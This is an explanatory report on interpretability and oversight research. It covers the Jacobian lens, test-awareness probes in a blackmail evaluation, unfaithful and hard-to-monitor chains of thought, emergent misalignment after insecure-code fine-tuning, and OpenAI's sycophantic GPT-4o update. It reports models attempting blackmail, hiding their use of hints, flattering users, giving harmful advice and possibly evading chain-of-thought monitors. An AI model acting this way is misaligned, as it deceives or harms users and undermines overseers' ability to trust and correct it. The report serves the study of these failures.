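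$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average covers 1,000 passages of text, all starting positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from there onwards. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

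Here norm rescales its input, $W_U$ gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Averaging matters because the effect of a change in any one prompt depends on what that prompt asks for. With invented numbers, a small push along a direction for "spider" might change the scores of three words like this:

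| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs does it have? | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Where does it live? | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| What animal is it? | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A story about the animal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

From the first prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight". Over many prompts, effects specific to one question mostly fade, and the word the model could use for the concept in general still ranks highest.

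An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last steps directly to an earlier layer, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions to represent information. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in early ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it often shows the final answer instead of the steps before it.

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding enough of these directions together could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and the rest lies outside the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more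 than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### Five tests of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues investigated whether this small part has a special role. They based their tests on global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which many separate processes share information through a common space of limited capacity. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in many they swapped one token direction for another mid-run.

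The first test examined how Sonnet 4.5 reports its internal states. When the model had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. After researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model named rugby.

To test deliberate control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens partway through the word "crookedly". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". But mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it did little to keep it out. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did lower the rate, so the model has some control, though less than the fruit example suggests.

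The evidence about silent reasoning is stronger. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the lens first, then 42, then 49.

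To test whether these swaps work equally well with directions outside the J-space, the researchers derived directions for the same concepts from average activations, without using the lens. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Chosen item reached the model's top five when it had to name one | Two-step question got the intended answer |
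|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part made up only about 6 to 7 per cent of the directions' variance in the naming test, and 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions. Some of the remaining effect also passed through the J-space. When the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering it in later layers, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

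To test flexible use, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps put the intended answer first, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the token directions may be a poor match for the directions it uses.

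In the fifth test, selectivity, the researchers looked for tasks that do not need the J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

The line-breaking task gave a similar result. When the model was only continuing a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that should have changed the count did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently uses the count in both cases but represents it in words only when the task requires that.

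### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the ten most active token directions over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

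The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge almost as well as before. Its predictions for most tokens of ordinary text also changed much less than they did on the two-step questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell considerably less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

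Suppression also made Sonnet 4.5's writing about experience mechanical and detached, though still fluent. This happened both when researchers asked it to narrate its own stream of consciousness and when it described an imaginary person's experience, so the effect is not specific to reports about itself.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

If a model writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested, researchers can read it there. Both translation methods may reveal that a model has recognised a test when its chain of thought does not mention it.

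One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions become more common when they should. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised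 the rate of flagged responses, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

These results support a comparison between conditions but not an absolute figure. Any one of 50 descriptions is enough to flag a response, so if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of responses would be flagged by accident. The rule can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly wrote that it was being tested. On other evaluations, some descriptions may refer only to the familiar format of an exam question.

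The Jacobian lens allowed a more direct test of whether the suspicion affects behaviour. In a similar blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. After Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 token directions of this kind, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. It still declined in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

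Neel Nanda thinks the blackmail result has a possible confound. Removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes early influences its later decision. The experiment shows that these directions affect the decision, but not that they do so through a belief the model leaves unstated.

### Commentary and reproductions

Nanda made this point in reviews that Anthropic invited and published with the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain and the usefulness of the lens. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They see clear parallels with the brain in the workspace's limited capacity and in the way many parts of the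 model can use the same information.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a piece of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a system with limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

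Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has several functions associated with conscious access, the availability of information for report and reasoning. They do not take a position on whether the model has subjective experience or claim that it reproduces the brain's full architecture. Dehaene and Naccache go further, because their theory holds that being conscious of something is having this kind of access to it. But they urge caution because Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and none of the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

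Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an average over just 25 passages. Swaps weakly changed what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The results on translation between languages also held up. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the reproduction or because the model is weaker.

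The result for two-step questions was ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping one partly swaps the other, so the experiment does not show two separate steps. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda finds that persuasive and thinks the Qwen questions were probably too easy. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens reads it approximately.

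Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean?". The Qwen study found that these tokens appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and that pushing the activations away from them made the model miss puns more often. English-language models may have a similar step that the lens cannot show, because English has no single token for it.

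### What stays outside the words

The lens misses things partly because it depends on single tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that can read longer words, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. The lens also gives no grammar, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and nobody knows whether the model has nothing there that it could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

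Better lenses might recover some of this, but the selectivity results suggest that much of the rest was never in words. After swaps in the J-space, the model still continued a Spanish text and broke lines in the right place. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features lined up with the J-space, and the rest were mostly about syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. The 10 per cent figure is only a rough guide, since it measures variation, but most of what happens between a prompt and an answer seems to lie outside the J-space.

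A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe the whole activation, including the part outside the J-space. Like a sparse autoencoder, it shows what an activation contains at one point but not the algorithm that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that the model cannot put some information into words. In their example, a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

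This limits what developers can conclude when they find nothing alarming. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does. An auditor who sees "fraud" in the lens while a model edits a file has a reason to investigate, but the edit could still be fraudulent if the word does not appear.

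## Comparing a model's own explanation with what happened inside

Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all need access to a model's activations, which ChatGPT's users do not have. Users can only read what the model writes about itself. A chain of thought can influence the answer, because each token in it becomes part of the input for later tokens, but an explanation requested after the answer cannot. A direct report on an internal state would have to describe activations that may never have appeared in the text.

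Explanations that a model gives after answering are the least reliable. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method, but its attribution graph showed a different one. More of the research is about the chain of thought.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can partly test whether a chain of thought is faithful without looking inside the model. Suppose a model picks C on a multiple-choice question, then picks B when researchers ask again and add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the hint probably caused the switch. If the written reasoning defends B on its merits without mentioning the professor, it omits the probable cause. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint switches 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it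 in 10, the rate is 25 per cent.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and 39 per cent for the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) summarises their results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on 12 open models. In the Anthropic study, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of honesty. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, the models acknowledged using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

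Young's rates were mostly higher. The 12 models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in 84.9 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain much of the difference. The kind of hint also mattered a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint only 16.7 per cent of the time when the hint was that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

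Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the cases where the program found none.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
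| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor probably arises because a word search counts any mention, even if the reasoning then claims to settle the question independently. The lowest rate may also be too low, because some answers switch by chance. In another condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to position A, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If about as many switches happened by chance with the "gave this answer before" hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and excluding them could raise the rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent.

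In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but that may be too strong, because a final answer normally leaves out most of the working. Either way, users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. This matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought since its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

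Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer yes to the reverse question, giving a plausible argument each time. A consistent method of comparing rivers would not produce both answers, so at least one argument does not give the model's real reason. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

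### When the answer depends on the written steps

Multiple-choice hints are a hard test for a chain of thought, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But when a calculation is too long to finish in one pass through the model's layers, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half its steps missing, those steps had little effect on the answer. According to Young's summary, the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task.

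OpenAI tested the demanding end of this range with mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to work on them during a programming task without saying so. OpenAI reports that a second model that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions always detected the mathematics. *OpenAI's Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

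This is good evidence that long reasoning leaves visible traces, but weaker evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The second model also had access to Astra's actions, and it only had to detect that mathematics was going on, not check whether each written step matched the computation.

A chain of thought can also be necessary for reaching an answer and still omit something important. For example, a model might have to write out a long calculation to rank job applicants, but give extra weight to one kind of experience because of an applicant's name. The model would use the arithmetic it wrote, but the text would never mention the name. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the first demonstrations of such failures. It requires the text to reflect the key factors that influenced the answer, but not every detail of the computation.

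### OpenAI's measurements

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Part of the evidence came from a test of controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid "XOR" but used the word, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

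OpenAI considered these failures reassuring. If a model cannot easily change its written reasoning on request, the text is more likely a by-product of solving the problem than something written for a reader. This inference is not strict, because a model could avoid one word and still write down every real step.

*Financial Express' AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that by September, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figures are not directly comparable because they are for longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

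OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. One test measured the difficulty, in minutes, of competition problems that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. This rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, although the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Models may therefore no longer need to write out their steps for some problems that once required it.

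The institute also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models. It was generally possible to follow, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. Some would probably make sense to a reader with the right context.

### Pachocki's warning

Three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on reading chains of thought "is progressively diminishing". He explains that OpenAI had relied on it because a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training rewards only the outcome and never grades the reasoning. But training this way does not make a model write down tendencies that operate without a chain of thought.

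Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pre-training has made them much more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, partly by combining the chain of thought with monitors that read activations.

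OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by grading chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would make them less informative.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports Pachocki's point about pre-training. Models with lower perplexity after pre-training could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average prediction loss, so the loss of 2.24 in the example about Paris corresponds to a perplexity of 9.4. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 9.4 equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss to 2.22 lowers the perplexity to 9.2.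 The purpose of pre-training is to lower perplexity, and this seems to make written reasoning less necessary.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation. Changes in architecture can add to the effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token.

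The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. The March study found that training on tasks with checkable answers reduced controllability more than tenfold, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. OpenAI says controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning are both imperfect proxies, but it still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent.

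### Can a model report a planted concept?

A model might instead report directly on its activations. To test whether it does, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed experiments in which researchers know what the correct report would be. The experiments, first published in October 2025, appear in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Lindsey first obtained a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters. In an injection trial, Lindsey added this direction to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about. In a control trial, Lindsey asked the same question but injected nothing. Without these controls, a model that always claimed to notice something would appear to detect every injection.

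*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of injection trials and made almost no false claims in the controls. A positive report was therefore much more informative than a negative one. If a model reported 20 of 100 injections and nothing in 100 controls, its "no" would be wrong in 80 of 180 cases. Some other models also succeeded, at lower rates.

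If an injected concept made the model write about shouting, the model could guess what had happened by reading its own words. In the capitals example, however, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought immediately, before its answer contained any such clue. Lindsey also required the report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it described. A correct report could still contain invented detail. Lindsey thinks Opus 4.1's description of the concept as "overly intense" may be an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question.

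Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and investigated a simpler explanation. Injecting a direction for capitals makes the model assign them a higher probability, so an ordinary lower-case prompt becomes unexpected. The model might infer from this mismatch that something is wrong, without any access to the activation itself. This would explain how it detects an injection better than how it names the right concept, although the kind of mismatch could also be a clue to the concept.

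Rivera and Africa (2026) found that a small amount of extra training greatly improved the reports. Their best model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in that training, with no false positives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treats this as support for its own finding that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. The training may also have created some of that ability. Either way, the later layers could use the information to produce a report, which was not obvious beforehand.

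### Checking a report

Readers can check some of what a model writes without examining its activations. They can verify a proof in a chain of thought line by line, whether or not the model reached it by those steps. An admission is also easy to test. If a model writes that it relied on a professor mentioned in the prompt, a researcher can delete the mention and see whether the answer changes back.

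Omissions from a model's explanation are harder to interpret. The hint experiments work because researchers know what they added, but an ordinary prompt has countless details that might have influenced the answer, and nobody can remove them all one by one. A model's claims about the method it used are even harder to check, because different methods can give the same answers. Researchers have to test such a claim by changing the model's activations.

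The same applies when a model reports a state that nobody planted. If ChatGPT writes that it is unsure of an answer, researchers can check a long record of its answers to see whether it makes more mistakes when it says this. If so, the statement is useful as a warning, but this doesn't show that it came from an internal signal of uncertainty. The model could instead have learned which kinds of questions people usually find difficult.

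## Behaviour that narrow training produced without anyone intending it

OpenAI's models have changed several times in ways nobody was training for. Researchers can compare the model before and after such a change, so they do not have to rely on what it writes about itself. OpenAI traced part of the cause to a feature inside the model in one case, but only to a training reward in others.

### GPT-4o and the insecure code

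In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment, later published in *Nature*, on GPT-4o, which ran in ChatGPT at the time. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case about 6,000. Each example paired a request for Python code with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention.

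The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". About 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but the researchers had picked these questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

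*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause it. The other control kept the same insecure answers and changed only the requests, so that users openly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a course on secure coding. That model did not become broadly misaligned either.

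Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user openly asks for insecure code, the request explains the code without any malicious intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99 per cent probability to an answer coming from a helpful assistant and 1 per cent to it coming from a malicious character. Unasked, the assistant would add a security hole to 1 per cent of its answers and the malicious character to 90 per cent. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious character rises to 48 per cent, and after two it is 99 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code, both would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. Gradient descent does not update probabilities this way, but it does favour changes that make the training answers more likely, and a shift towards the malicious character does that only when the user did not ask for insecure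 code.

### The toxic persona feature

In June 2025, a team at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), first showed that the effect extends beyond code to training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

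A language model had written the wrong advice on request, so its text might have passed on a malicious tone. To check this, the team also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for producing its own wrong answers. It became misaligned too, most strongly in a version without safety training, and its chain of thought sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward score contains far less information than a written example, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to behave this way.

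The team then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that has only been through pre-training. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much the average activation of each feature $i$ had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases across nine misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They then selected ten that strongly affected misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.

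The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. In web text, it is most active on speech by morally dubious characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War joking about the people they had shot at. In chat data, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Lowering it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice.

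Steering GPT-4o succeeded partly because the team chose the features for their ability to steer it. Stronger evidence is that the feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and that this increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment required about 25 per cent bad answers for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

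These results support the explanation that GPT-4o learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens one that would write the bad answers, along with that character's other habits. However, the method somewhat favours this explanation, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can show that an old feature has become stronger but has no feature for anything that fine-tuning created from scratch.

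The toxic persona is also only part of the change. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become weaker. The one that weakened most is normally active at the start of every assistant message and on text that resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers. Many of the other features that could restore alignment caused little misalignment when researchers lowered them, so they seem to protect against the bad behaviour without driving it.

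Nobody has traced how these features lead to a particular answer. Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas raising a sarcasm feature did increase them. Wang and colleagues write that explaining such differences may require studying the model's circuits.

### Retraining that hides the problem

The change seemed easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned answers back down to 0.1 per cent, all from one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although on a broader set of tests some bad behaviour remained slightly above its original level.

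Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a model can pass the usual questions and still misbehave on others. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They asked the eight questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the training data.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, normal questions | Misaligned, Python format |
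|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Retraining worked better than mixing. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers in the Python format only 0.41 per cent of the time. That is still ten times its rate on normal questions.

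The same method revealed a weakness in the control where users openly asked for insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions imitated those requests. The rate was only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, so the original conclusion holds fairly well for that model.

### Replications and rival accounts

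Researchers outside OpenAI can fine-tune GPT-4o but cannot read its activations, so they have tested the persona explanation on open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's method on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 17 and 35 per cent. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, raising a single feature for jailbreak personas produced a rate of 62 per cent.

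They also ran a control that partly addresses the worry about selection, steering three of the models with random features from the same list of large increases. At the best strength, these caused misalignment in at most 0.2 per cent of answers on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for features chosen because their descriptions suggested a bad character. Most of the chosen features also had little effect, so a sinister description is a useful clue but not proof that a feature causes misalignment.

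Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and a lot of mocking opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model misaligned while keeping it coherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages did so, with misalignment rates of up to 10 per cent. OpenAI's team had also found less than 1 per cent misalignment from human-written data once they excluded incoherent models. The persona account does not explain why the source of the text matters so much. The cause may be the question-and-answer format or something about the way language models write.

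Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The smaller models that Vetter and colleagues studied all became misaligned, but they had been trained on bad advice, which usually has a stronger effect than code. Schreiber and Goldstein also checked their models at intervals during training and found that, on average, the models gained 93 per cent of their coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared. They therefore describe the effect as overtraining and recommend stopping training early.

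This is good practical advice, but it only covers when misalignment appears, not why. The timing doesn't quite fit the simplest persona account, because a malicious character that helped the model learn to write insecure code should show up while the model is learning it. But the character might grow stronger internally before it affects the answers, as the toxic persona feature did when OpenAI increased the share of bad data.

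Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, which could mean that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports evidence against this. In Qwen2.5 models, it measured movement back towards the less aligned base model separately from movement towards a misaligned persona, and found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Some models whose parameters were all adjusted in fine-tuning lost all their alignment training by this measure, yet hardly misbehaved. Misalignment appeared when fine-tuning instead trained small additions to the model. That difference may not apply to other models, because *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both became less aligned after training on insecure code, and OpenAI's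 fine-tuning service adjusts all their parameters.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close a prompt's activations were to those of the training data. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

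Li and colleagues also told four models to act evil, without fine-tuning them. On average, the models' behaviour had almost no relation to distance from the training data, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. But the models differed widely, from −0.66 for one to +0.69 for another. The result is also consistent with a persona that emerges mainly in contexts similar to the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own findings.

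Their evidence against a single shared direction is stronger. In one open model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, but the one from insecure code was almost perpendicular to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent. OpenAI's toxic persona feature, however, became more active after training on either code or advice. The results may differ because GPT-4o differs from the open model, or because a direction calculated from average answers partly captures the answers' format.

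### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The insecure-code models were experiments, but OpenAI also unintentionally made GPT-4o sycophantic in an update it released to ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI had also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not published the reward weights, but invented numbers show how a modest shift could have this effect.

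| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

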